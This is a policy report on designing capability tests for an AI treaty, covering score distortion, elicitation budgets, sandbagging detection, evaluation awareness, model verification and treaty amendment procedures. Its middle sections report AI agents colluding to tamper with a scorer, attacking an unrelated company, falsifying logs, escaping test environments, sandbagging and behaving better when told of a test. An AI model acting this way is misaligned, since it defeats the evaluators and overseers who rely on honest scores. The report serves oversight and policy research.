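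An inspector trying to tell a real loss of skill from one confined to the test would need both versions of the model, with and without the cuts, and at least two more tests. One would use new tasks in the same format, and the other would require the same skill in a different format.

| Company's test | New tasks, same format | Same skill, different format | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
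| Falls | No change | No change | The developer targeted the test's own tasks |
| Falls | Falls | No change | The loss is confined to the test's format |
| Falls | Falls | Falls | The model has lost real ability |

British and American government institutes had already tested K3 in a different format. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that K3 got an average of 17 steps into a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest American models got 28.5 steps in. Running both versions of K3.1 Pro through the same attack would give the inspector a result for the third column. But a small drop would not prove that the cuts were cosmetic, because attacking a network takes more than the ability to exploit one flaw.

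Training records would help as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting the kind of outside evaluators he wants the law to require, with access to training processes as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. An evaluator with that access could see whether a company had removed all security material from the training data or only what looked like Test T. The evaluator could also give the model a little extra security training. If the missing ability came back almost at once, the model had probably kept most of it.

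### Agents that attacked their own grader

Models can distort a score even when their developer wants it to be accurate. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity benchmark on many AI agents that should have been isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and worked together to fool or tamper with the automated scorer. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents also falsified parts of the records of their actions. The figures are approximate because METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

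The agents that first looked for a way to cheat had usually been given tasks that were impossible by mistake. Faulty tasks can therefore do more damage when capable agents take the test than they did in SWE-bench Verified, where they made scores somewhat less accurate. Agents attacked Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with the test. Constantin reports that K3 also broke out of a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online.

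All these agents were trying to raise their scores. Successful cheating would usually set off a danger trigger falsely, though a council might reasonably worry about a model that can hack its scorer. The secretariat would have to run the scorer and store the records on machines that the model cannot reach, and confirm beforehand that somebody can solve each task. A model might also deliberately score low, which would help a developer that wanted to avoid the duty. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) borrows a term from car regulation for models that detect a test and behave differently during it.

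### How carmakers learned the test

European regulators tested cars for decades on a fixed laboratory cycle from United Nations vehicle regulations. A car on rollers followed a set pattern of speeds for 1,180 seconds, covering about 11 km with gentle acceleration. Every manufacturer knew the pattern in advance, just as every AI developer would know the tasks in Test T if all 200 were published.

Manufacturers designed engines and gearboxes to do well at those speeds. They also prepared the test cars, for example by charging the battery fully or using the warm end of the permitted temperature range. Much of this was legal. Using data on drivers' fuel use, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that real carbon dioxide emissions were about 9% above the official figure for new cars in 2001 and about 42% above it in 2015.

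Over those years the official average for new cars in the European Union fell 29%, from about 170 grams per kilometre to about 120. With the gap added back, the on-road average fell only 8%, from about 185 grams to about 170.

The Volkswagen case involved a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides, and outright fraud. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars in the United States with portable measuring equipment on board. Two were Volkswagens, which had passed the laboratory test but emitted between 5 and 35 times the legal limit on the road. The company blamed technical problems. Regulators kept asking questions and refused to approve its next models, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software recognised the test and turned up the pollution controls. The software, installed in about 11 million cars worldwide, used clues such as the position of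 the steering wheel to detect that the car was on rollers.

From September 2017, the European Union required new models to pass a road test for nitrogen oxides as well as the laboratory test. A drive lasts 90 to 120 minutes in ordinary traffic, so manufacturers cannot know its exact course in advance. Traffic, weather and portable equipment make road results vary more than laboratory results, and regulators at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. A treaty that moved from a fixed set of tasks to unpredictable ones would also have to tolerate more error or run longer tests.

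For carbon dioxide, the European Union adopted a longer and more realistic laboratory cycle, but real emissions from petrol and diesel cars sold in 2021 were still about a fifth above the official figures. The new cycle also gave manufacturers, which had spent years lowering their official figures, a temporary incentive to raise them. Future limits would be a percentage cut from each company's starting figure on the new cycle, so a higher starting figure made later targets easier to meet. In 2018 the European Commission reported that companies were declaring figures about 4.5% higher, on average, than the tests had measured. Legislators responded by basing the starting figures on measurements rather than declared values.

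The West Virginia researchers could measure harm directly with a road test, because exhaust gas is the same substance on the road and in the laboratory. AI inspectors cannot measure a model's danger by letting someone attempt a real attack with it. The nearest equivalent is another test that the developer could not prepare for.

### Defences and what they cost

| Defence | How it helps | Main weakness | Main cost |
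|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Developers cannot prepare for particular tasks | Tasks leak through use | Guarding and replacing tasks |
| Fresh twin test | A gap between the two scores exposes distortion | Training on the format affects both tests | Writing and calibrating a second test |
| Reworded tasks | Catches memorised wording | A model that learned the method still solves them | Checking that difficulty has not changed |
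| Random draw from a large bank | Knowing a few tasks is worth little | Fails if much of the bank leaks | Writing and checking thousands of tasks |

A held-out test works best the first time it is used. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can record every task. Even if it runs elsewhere, the developer can learn from the scores by keeping each change that lowers them. The secretariat could limit this by announcing only whether the model reached 60%, but then a company at 45% would lose the early warning that makes a fixed score useful to it. Keeping the tasks secret also means that outsiders have to trust whoever holds them, and it does not stop developers from training for the test's format. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular on Chatbot Arena, even though users there constantly write new questions.

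Rewording test questions is the easiest defence, but the MuSR results suggest it is weak, since training on reworded versions raised scores about as much as training on exact copies.

A large bank of tasks limits how far a developer can lower a model's score by exploiting a leak. Suppose a model can solve 66% of the tasks. If the test always uses the same 200 tasks and all of them leak, the developer can choose almost any score up to 66%. If the secretariat instead draws 200 tasks from a bank of 5,000, of which 200 have leaked, making the model fail every leaked task lowers its expected score by only 2.6 points (66% of 4%), to 63.4%. If 1,000 have leaked, the expected score falls by 13.2 points, to 52.8%, and the model avoids the duty. Writing and checking 5,000 tasks at ten hours each would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of one person's work. OpenAI calls private authorship by experts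 "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary".

A twin test can expose distortion after it has happened. Suppose Test T is public and a model scores 52% on it, safely below the trigger. The secretariat then gives the model a twin test of 200 new tasks of the same kind, and it scores 66%. To check whether the new tasks are just easier, the secretariat runs both tests on five older models that finished training before Test T existed. They score an average of 2 points lower on the twin, so the new tasks are slightly harder. An undistorted model with 52% on Test T should therefore score about 50% on the twin, and this one scored 16 points more.

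The standard error of the gap between two 200-task scores is about 4.9 points for this model. For the average of the five older models it is about 2.2 points (5/√5). Together these give:

√(4.9² + 2.2²) ≈ 5.4 points

The unexplained 16 points are about three standard errors, a gap that luck would produce roughly once in 700 tests. Something has lowered the public score, though the numbers aren't enough to tell whether the developer did it on purpose.

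Smaller distortions are harder to find. If the secretariat investigates only when a gap exceeds 1.645 standard errors, or about 9 points, a developer can usually lower a model's public score from 63% to 57% without triggering an investigation. Investigating gaps above 5 points would catch more of these cases, but it would also flag about one in six models whose scores had not been distorted. The parties can avoid most of this problem by using the twin score to decide whether the duty begins. The model in the example would then trigger the duty at 66%, and a developer would gain nothing by distorting only the public score.

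The twin test would not detect that a developer had weakened its model on the format as a whole, because the model might score 52% on both tests. The secretariat would need a different kind of test, such as a simulated attack on a network, and results from older models to show what score on it normally goes with 52% on Test T. That comparison is less precise because the formats differ, so it could justify an investigation more easily than an automatic halt.

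## How much of a model's ability the test brings out

A developer can lower its model's score on Test T without changing the training data by running the test under poor conditions. The same model might score 45% when testers stop it early and 61% when they let it keep working. Because the score depends on the test conditions as well as the model, a treaty that specifies only a score leaves unclear what that score measures.

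### What moves a score

The computing budget has some of the largest measured effects. Testers usually count it in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) has varied this budget in several sets of tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that, at an 80% success rate, the best models had a time horizon of about 2 hours on narrow hacking tasks with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. A duty that began at 8 hours would therefore apply to the same models under the larger budget but not the smaller one.

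A model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. A low token limit therefore rules out the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that worry a treaty's drafters most. No model completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

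On AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same amount to the success rate. Suppose a model scores 45% on Test T with 2.5 million tokens per task, and each doubling adds 4 points. It would score 49% with 5 million, 53% with 10 million, 57% with 20 million and 61% with 40 million. The developer could stop at 20 million and truthfully report a score below the trigger level.

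Raising a score by letting the model use more tokens takes money but little skill. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The operator needed no particular technical knowledge.

A larger budget doesn't help on every test. Every model that AISI tested on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, stopped improving within the usual budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that a larger budget raised scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but made no meaningful difference in a network defense exercise. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. Test T's computer-security tasks probably allow this kind of checking.

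Scores also depend on the agent software, the program around the model that lets it run commands, use tools and keep track of what it has done. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used software that summarised earlier work whenever the record grew too long, so that a model could keep going. The model could also submit up to 999 answers per run. They deliberately chose simple methods, so their scores are a lower bound on what a determined team could get.

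In half of the main runs, the software gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right. This helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. Whether a treaty test should allow such feedback depends on the danger being tested, because a hacker usually finds out at once whether a break-in has worked, while a novice growing a virus may not know for days.

How testers count refusals can change a result just as much. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says it is standard to run cybersecurity tests without the safeguards that released models have, but a model may still refuse. In one AISI test, the task was to escape a simulated restricted environment without alerting a monitor. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off refused in 64% of runs and escaped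 undetected in 45% of the rest. If the testers had counted refusals as failures, its score would have been about 16% (0.36 × 0.45).

Extra training can raise a score too. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) further trained a small open model on hacking challenges, and its success rate on one benchmark rose from 2.0% to 7.7%. A developer could object that such training adds ability instead of bringing it out. The objection is weak for a model that anyone can download, because an attacker could do the same training. For a model kept on the developer's own computers, the strength of the objection depends on how likely the parties think theft is.

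### How many attempts count

A model that usually fails a task may still succeed if it can try again. Let p be its chance of success on one attempt. It fails once with probability 1 − p, and it fails k independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. So its chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 20% chance per attempt and ten attempts, this gives 1 − 0.8^10 = 0.89, or about 89%.

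The clause "scores 60% or more on Test T" doesn't specify the number of attempts. If any success counts, a model with a 20% chance of solving each task on each attempt has an expected score of 20% with one attempt per task, 59% with four, and 67% with five. A developer that wants to avoid the duty can therefore use four attempts, while a rival that wants to impose it can insist on five.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of the other results. This assumption is often wrong because a model can solve some tasks easily and others not at all. The three models below all average a 20% success rate on a single attempt.

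| Model's chance on each task | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on every task | 20% | 67% | 89% |
| 40% on half the tasks, zero on the rest | 20% | 46% | 50% |
| Certain on a fifth of the tasks, zero on the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Only the first model ever reaches 60%. Real models tend to fall between the two. The model in *Cyber-Zero* solved 7.7% of the challenges with one attempt and 9.6% with two, whereas the formula would predict 14.8% with two. Testers should therefore run the repeated attempts instead of calculating the result from a single-attempt score. The assumption can also fail in the other direction, because a model that has access to its earlier failures may be more likely to succeed on later attempts than on its first.

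How testers divide a token budget also affects the score. McFadyen and colleagues found that separate attempts help most on question-and-answer tests, and least on tasks where the model works step by step in an environment that remembers its actions. On hacking tasks, ten attempts of 5 million tokens each may therefore produce a different score from one attempt of 50 million. *CT0* (2026) argues that a best-of-several score and a single-attempt score don't belong on the same scale.

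Drafters could base the number of attempts a test allows on how many an attacker would get. Someone searching for flaws in a copy of a program can try thousands of times unnoticed, but an attacker breaking into a guarded network might get one chance before the defenders respond.

### Fixed conditions or the best available

Annex A could require every tester to use the same agent program, 2.5 million tokens and one attempt. Any two testers would then get about the same result. But the annex would describe methods from the year the parties wrote it, and attackers would use newer ones.

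AISI measures time horizons with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and a simple agent program, although it knows that both understate what models can do. The fixed conditions let it compare models, and without the cap, success rates would be too high to calculate a horizon. A treaty could likewise keep a test useful for longer by limiting the token budget, but the test would then measure less of the ability that the parties care about.

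The shortfall also tends to grow, because newer models make better use of a large token budget. For models released over about a year, AISI found that the trend was roughly 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. At that ratio, a horizon that appeared to double every 4.8 months with the small budget would double every 3 months with the large one.

The alternative is to require "the best available elicitation". That wording still applies as testing methods improve, but somebody has to judge whether the testers tried hard enough. If a developer reports 58% and a rival state insists that a better agent program would have reached 65%, the parties again have to argue about each model.

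One compromise is a minimum budget. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would find by checking whether more computing power still lets a model solve harder tasks. A treaty might require testers to keep doubling the budget until a doubling adds less than 2 points. In the example above, every doubling adds 4 points, so testers would continue until the test was nearly saturated unless the clause also set a maximum, which it needs to do.

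The parties can set the maximum budget per attempt according to whom they fear. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at large budgets indicate what a well-resourced actor could do, and results at small ones indicate what everyone else could do. It would make sense to state the limit in money. Suppose Annex A allows $50 per attempt and tokens cost $1 per million, so the model gets 50 million tokens. If the price halves, it gets 100 million and scores about 4 points more. The test becomes stricter without an amendment, as it should, since attacks have become cheaper too. The annex would have to name a reference price, or a developer could reduce its model's token budget by charging more.

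With 200 tasks and ten attempts at each, that test would cost up to $100,000, or up to $2 million at a billion tokens per attempt. Either sum is small for a company training frontier models, but it would be a noticeable expense for an agency that tested many models.

Another compromise, the cheapest but probably the least reliable, is to test under inexpensive fixed conditions and widen the safety margin. The earlier example allowed 5 points for weak elicitation, which would be far too few here, since going from 2.5 million to 40 million tokens adds 16 points. The right allowance also differs between tests, because extra computing adds little on some. The allowance would also need to grow as models got better at using a larger budget.

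The parties could instead bring in an outside team to get the highest score it can. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that effective evaluations may require further training of the model or access to its internal workings, which ordinary customers don't have. The team would still have to judge which methods to try, but the treaty could limit its time and money and count its score only if the secretariat could repeat the method on fresh tasks. The parties would then dispute whether a particular method reaches 60%, which the secretariat can check, rather than whether a better method might exist.

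That rule works best when combined with a minimum budget. The secretariat would run the standard test on every model, and the outside team would examine those that scored close to the trigger level. The team's result could raise a model's score but never lower it, so a developer would gain nothing from a weak team.

### Deliberate underperformance

Better test conditions help only if the model uses them. A developer that controls the test can deliberately lower the score (sandbagging) by choosing weak conditions, or by training or instructing the model to do badly. Having the secretariat run the test stops the developer from choosing weak conditions, but the developer could still submit a model it has already trained or instructed to do badly.

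*Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the law firm CMS's summary of a December 2025 AISI report, states that some models could strategically underperform, or sandbag, when prompted to. A state or company could therefore probably arrange for a model to sandbag. AISI had no evidence at that point of models doing so spontaneously, but that finding is a year old and much more capable models have appeared since, so it offers limited reassurance now.

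AISI has also compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging in an exercise. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that it might take one to five years to develop a way to prove that a test has adequately elicited a model's abilities, even if the developer or model was trying to underperform. They added that such proof may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems.

Inspectors can also look at what a model does outside the test. If it scores 40% on Test T while the company's security staff rely on it for much harder work, its score is probably too low. Reading the model's written reasoning may reveal that it failed on purpose, but this check is becoming less useful. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working. Models that AISI had tested earlier could do this only for problems that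 would take about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Models that suspect a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such evaluations test how a model behaves, for example whether it deceives users or breaks rules when it has the chance. The result is worrying for these tests because a model might behave well only when it suspects someone is checking.

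A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it or acting differently because of it. cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how suspicion changes the model's behaviour. The company found that awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But that figure doesn't show whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much.

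A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour substantially. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and the comparison covers one artificial task, chosen because it had been revealing before, so it can't establish a general rate.

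A very high rate of suspicion also makes the effect harder to measure. If a model suspects a test in 96% of 500 runs, only 20 runs are left in which it doesn't. Even if it never misbehaved in those 20, its true rate of misbehaviour when unsuspecting could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. AISI has built a tool that simulates deployment more realistically, which may produce more unsuspecting runs.

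Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe that nothing is real.

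The 96% result matters much less for capability scores. A model can't break into a network just because it suspects the network is a test, so a score of 65% on Test T is still good evidence of ability. Nearly any capable model could recognise 200 security puzzles as a test anyway. Low scores become somewhat less certain, because a model that recognises a danger test could choose to fail it. But recognising a test gives a model no reason to fail, and the 96% result doesn't measure how often models fail on purpose.

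Test awareness is a manageable problem for a treaty that imposes a duty when a model reaches a capability score, provided the treaty guards against sandbagging. It is a more serious problem for a treaty that lifts a duty when a model behaves safely, because a model could behave safely just because it suspects it is being tested.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

The tested model may differ from the one in use even if nobody cheats, because companies often keep changing a model after outside testers have seen it. Anthropic gave AISI two versions of Claude Mythos Preview. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the earlier version completed one simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. McFadyen and colleagues note that the later version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks. A clause should specify which versions need a test, including those a company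 uses only internally.

To check that two copies match, inspectors can compare digital fingerprints. A computer turns the model's file into a short string of characters, called a hash, and changing even one number in the file produces a different string. The procedure would have three steps:

1. The secretariat records the hash of the model and its operating code during the test.
2. Chips with a protected area, which the operator can't secretly alter, compute the hash again when the model runs for customers or staff, and sign the result.
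3. Inspectors compare the two.

Scher and Thiergart consider this mostly solved in principle. But in 2024, Nvidia's protected mode worked only on single chips, and nobody had shown that it could withstand an attack by a well-equipped state. A hash also can't distinguish a trivial update from a major one, so they suggest tamper-proof records of every change, which could show that a new version differs only slightly from the tested one.

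Simpler checks are available sooner, as their estimates from 2024 indicate.

| Check | Time to develop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer reports its own results | Under a year | Gives very little confidence |
| International inspectors watch the test | Under a year | Enough access to be sure of the model may expose secrets |
| Signed hashes from protected chips | 1 to 4 years | The chips may not be secure against states |
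| Outsiders infer ability from a model's use in the world | 1 to 3 years | Misses models that stay inside a company |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Under a year | Secret internal models are harder to assess |

If a model is on sale, the secretariat can also repeat the test as an ordinary customer and see whether the score is similar, allowing for chance and for any safeguards on the public version. It can't do this for a model that a company keeps for its own AI research. AI research and cyber operations are the two uses that Scher and Thiergart think outsiders would find hard to detect.

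### Evaluators inside the company

The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes could cover that gap. Besides checking safety commitments and reporting incidents, they could notice if staff use a stronger model than the one the secretariat tested, or if the company's engineers get much better results with different agent software.

Anthropic's experience gives some evidence that outside access helps. In July 2026 the company searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, it discovered a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident there. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. Preparing the records for METR was enough to expose the gap, so METR didn't have to find the fourth incident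 itself.

An evaluator may see evidence that it can't publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR study how far AI was speeding up the company's research, but kept the right to remove non-public information from the published account. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and which important kinds were missing.

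A treaty makes that conflict worse, because the council includes the states whose companies would benefit from the secrets. A score helps because an evaluator can report that a model reached 61% under the conditions in Annex A without revealing how the company built it. But if the company disputes the result, the evaluator may need to show the agent software, the training methods or the records of individual attempts. The treaty should therefore give evaluators the right to send this material to a small group within the secretariat, and to report publicly when a company has withheld it.

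## Writing the clause that lets the test be changed

Test T will need new tasks when old ones leak, new running conditions as agent software improves, and eventually a successor. The example clause in the first section leaves all these changes to a two-thirds vote of the council, so replacing one leaked task would take the same vote as doubling the trigger level. Older treaties make changes in several other ways, which differ in who can block a change, how long it takes and whether it binds a state that disagrees.

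### Amendments that states must ratify

Formal amendment is usually the slowest route. Under *Article XV* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a conference meets to consider an amendment only if a third of the parties support doing so. A majority of all parties must then vote for the amendment, and a single vote against blocks it. It binds everyone 30 days after every state that voted for it has ratified (formally accepted) it, so one slow legislature can delay it indefinitely.

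An amendment rule that requires acceptance by only two thirds of the parties can also fail. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) used that rule for its 1960 convention on safety at sea. According to the IMO's *Conventions* page, none of the amendments it adopted between 1966 and 1973 received enough acceptances to take effect. In 1974 the IMO put the changes into a new convention instead. The number of acceptances needed grows with membership. A treaty that took effect with 25 parties needs 60 acceptances to be amended once it has 90.

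### Votes that bind the minority

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a faster procedure for changing its numbers, which takes about a year. Under the current text of *Article 2*, published by the UN Environment Programme, states must receive a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. They first try to reach consensus. If that fails, two thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after states are notified, and it binds even those that voted against it.

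States adopted a set of adjustments and an amendment in Copenhagen in November 1992. The adjustments became binding on all parties the following September, according to the UN's *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. States also need amendments because adjustments can only change the limits on chemicals already listed, not add new ones. A treaty with the same division could quickly change the level on Test T, but would need ratification to add a test for a new danger.

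The original protocol, also published by UNEP, protected large users differently, by requiring the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of all consumption of the controlled chemicals. An AI treaty could similarly require support from states that together host at least half of the world's AI computing. A state that hosted more than half would then have a veto.

A vote can't bind a state that leaves before the change takes effect. Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal from an AI agreement, partly because the fastest frontier data center took about four months to build. That period would let a dissenting state leave before a Montreal-style adjustment applied to it, while the 12 months' notice in the draft by Scher and colleagues would not.

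### Changes that take effect unless states object

After the failures of the 1960s, the IMO adopted "tacit acceptance", which treats silence as consent. Amendments to most of the technical annexes of the 1974 safety convention take effect after a set period unless more than a third of states object, or the objectors own at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. The period is normally two years and never less than one. In practice, amendments generally take 18 to 24 months.

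An amendment adopted by tacit acceptance doesn't necessarily bind governments that object to it. One annex clause, quoted in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, lets a third of governments block an amendment and exempts any government that doesn't accept it. Such an exemption would defeat the purpose of a score trigger, because the state whose company was about to reach the new level could exempt itself.

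The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a stricter version for its annex on chemicals, which lists substances subject to inspection and other checks:

1. The head of the OPCW, the organisation that runs the convention, evaluates a proposed change within 60 days.
2. The OPCW's executive council makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. Every party has 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation stands.
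4. If even one party objects, the full conference of parties decides at its next session, by two thirds if it can't reach consensus.
5. An approved change normally binds all parties 180 days after they receive notice.

If no one objects, this takes about a year (90 + 90 + 180 = 360 days). According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the nuclear test-ban treaty has a similar route for technical changes, with the same 60-day and 90-day limits.

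States first updated the chemicals annex after a nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The decisions in the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) give the dates. On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals, and the executive council recommended this exactly 90 days later. A state objected, so the proposal went to the conference. Russia's own proposal also met an objection. On 27 November 2019, the conference adopted the first proposal and a revised version of Russia's. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, according to OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

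That was 600 days after the first proposal, long enough for AI time horizons to grow about 45-fold at METR's November 2026 rate. More than half of the delay, 317 days, passed between the recommendation and the conference's decision. A standing council that decided within 30 days and then gave 30 days' notice would have finished in about five months.

Russia could also use the single objection to bargain. According to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, Russia opposed the first proposal until other states accepted its alternative additions. Under the same rule, a state could delay a replacement for Test T until it got a concession on an unrelated test.

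Even a binding change may not apply to companies on the day it takes effect internationally. Canada co-sponsored the first proposal, but its treaty series lists the changes as in force for Canada only from 5 February 2021, eight months after the OPCW's date. Countries have to apply a score trigger to developers through national law, so the treaty should also set a deadline for doing so.

### Delegation, formulas and expiry dates

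The European Union delegates changes to its executive, the European Commission. Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* lets the Commission amend the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold and supplement the benchmarks used to judge whether a model has "high impact capabilities". Article 97 grants this power for five years from August 2024, after which it renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council, where member governments vote, opposes renewal. Either body can also block an individual change within three months, or six if it asks for more time. No single government can block a change, and changes that take effect bind all member states.

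A treaty agency would have no parliament above it, so states may want some other check on its experts. Article VII of the 1991 convention on marking plastic explosives has one that could work here. States have 90 days to comment on a draft change to the technical annex, and the convention's council invites any state that objects to consult an expert commission. The council considers the commission's report before deciding whether to propose the change.

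A formula can move a limit without a vote. For example, a compute threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP could fall by a factor of three each year, to match the historical rate of improvement in algorithms. After two years it would be 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. If algorithms improved fivefold each year instead, the threshold would be 2.8 times too high by then (25/9), and correcting the formula would take an amendment.

A trigger level needs such a formula less, because a test score already measures ability. A formula that set the level 10 points above last year's best score would be harmful, since models could improve by 9 points every year without ever reaching it. A formula is better suited to the conditions under which the test is run, as in the earlier example of a token budget that rises when tokens get cheaper.

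An expiry date gives more power to states that want the trigger to end. If Test T lapses after three years unless two thirds of the council renew it, just over a third can end the trigger by refusing. Finke considers a fixed term followed by a conference on extension, but notes that outside interests could focus their lobbying on that date. The European arrangement continues unless somebody opposes it, which avoids an accidental lapse but puts less pressure on anyone to reconsider the rules.

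| Route | Who can block a change | Time | Does it bind dissenters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full amendment (chemical weapons) | Any state that votes no | No limit | Yes, but only if nobody votes no |
| Majority vote (Montreal Protocol) | Over a third of voters, or half of either group of countries | About 12 months | Yes |
| Tacit acceptance (IMO) | Over a third of states, or the owners of half the tonnage | 18 to 24 months | Depends on the treaty |
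| Chemicals annex | One state can force a vote, and over a third can win it | About 12 months, or 20 in the 2018–2020 case | Yes |
| Delegation (European Union) | Parliament or the Council | 3 to 6 months after the Commission acts | Yes |
| Formula | Nobody, once it is in the treaty | Immediate | Yes |
| Expiry date | Whoever can prevent renewal | Fixed in advance | Yes, until the trigger lapses |

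### Revision clauses in AI treaty drafts

The draft by Scher and colleagues combines fast temporary changes with a veto. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of its technical body can change a compute threshold immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either initial member, the United States or China, can veto approval. Scher and colleagues say that requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. But it also makes the limits harder to tighten as algorithms improve, so the veto favors the less cautious of the two states.

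Amendments to the main text also need only the Executive Council's consensus. Other states can recommend amendments but cannot vote on them. A state that rejects an amendment can withdraw, but it must then give up its large clusters of AI chips or permanently disable them.

A separate online version of this treaty, from If Anyone Builds It, gives other states more say. *Article XIV* requires every party to accept an amendment, unless the council has recommended it, in which case it passes if no party rejects it within 90 days. The technical secretariat can change definitions and methods with a simple majority of the council. *Article IV* applies this second procedure to the compute thresholds, but requires two thirds of the council to exempt a particular activity, such as medical technology. Raising the limit for everyone therefore seems easier than exempting one activity.

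*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, which are expected to fall over time. The draft treaty contains no voting rule for those meetings. A future agency would adjust the thresholds, but the draft commits states only to negotiate its creation. If those talks failed, it would be unclear who could change the thresholds. States could still add stricter rules of their own, including ones based on benchmark performance.

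The Conditional AI Safety Treaty leaves such changes to national AI safety institutes. According to a summary by the Existential Risk Observatory, which proposed the treaty, the institutes could add other metrics to its compute threshold. They could therefore introduce a test score without asking states to ratify the change. The main recommendations include no procedure for settling disagreements between institutes, such as the American and Chinese ones.

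For national law, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that a government agency review at least once a year which developers the rules cover. The criteria would start with training compute and company size, though Anthropic expects that a capability threshold may make sense later. It also wants procedural, judicial and structural safeguards against overbroad agency discretion. An annual review doesn't require anyone to change these thresholds.

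### A sample clause

Scher and colleagues let the technical body update its own tests, which is fairly safe because the results only inform later decisions. If a score triggered the duty automatically, the same freedom would let the technical body change when the duty begins. The clause below therefore gives a different body authority over each kind of change. It assumes that the test designer is an independent institute and that the secretariat keeps a set of older "reference models" that it can retest at any time.

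1. The test designer may replace tasks in Test T that have leaked or contain errors, up to 50 of the 200 in a year. New tasks must cover the same skills, and the reference models' average score must stay within 1 point of its original value.
2. The secretariat may replace Test T, or change the running conditions in Annex A, after running the old and new versions side by side under Annex B. The change takes effect 60 days after the secretariat notifies the parties, unless a majority of the council votes to reject it.
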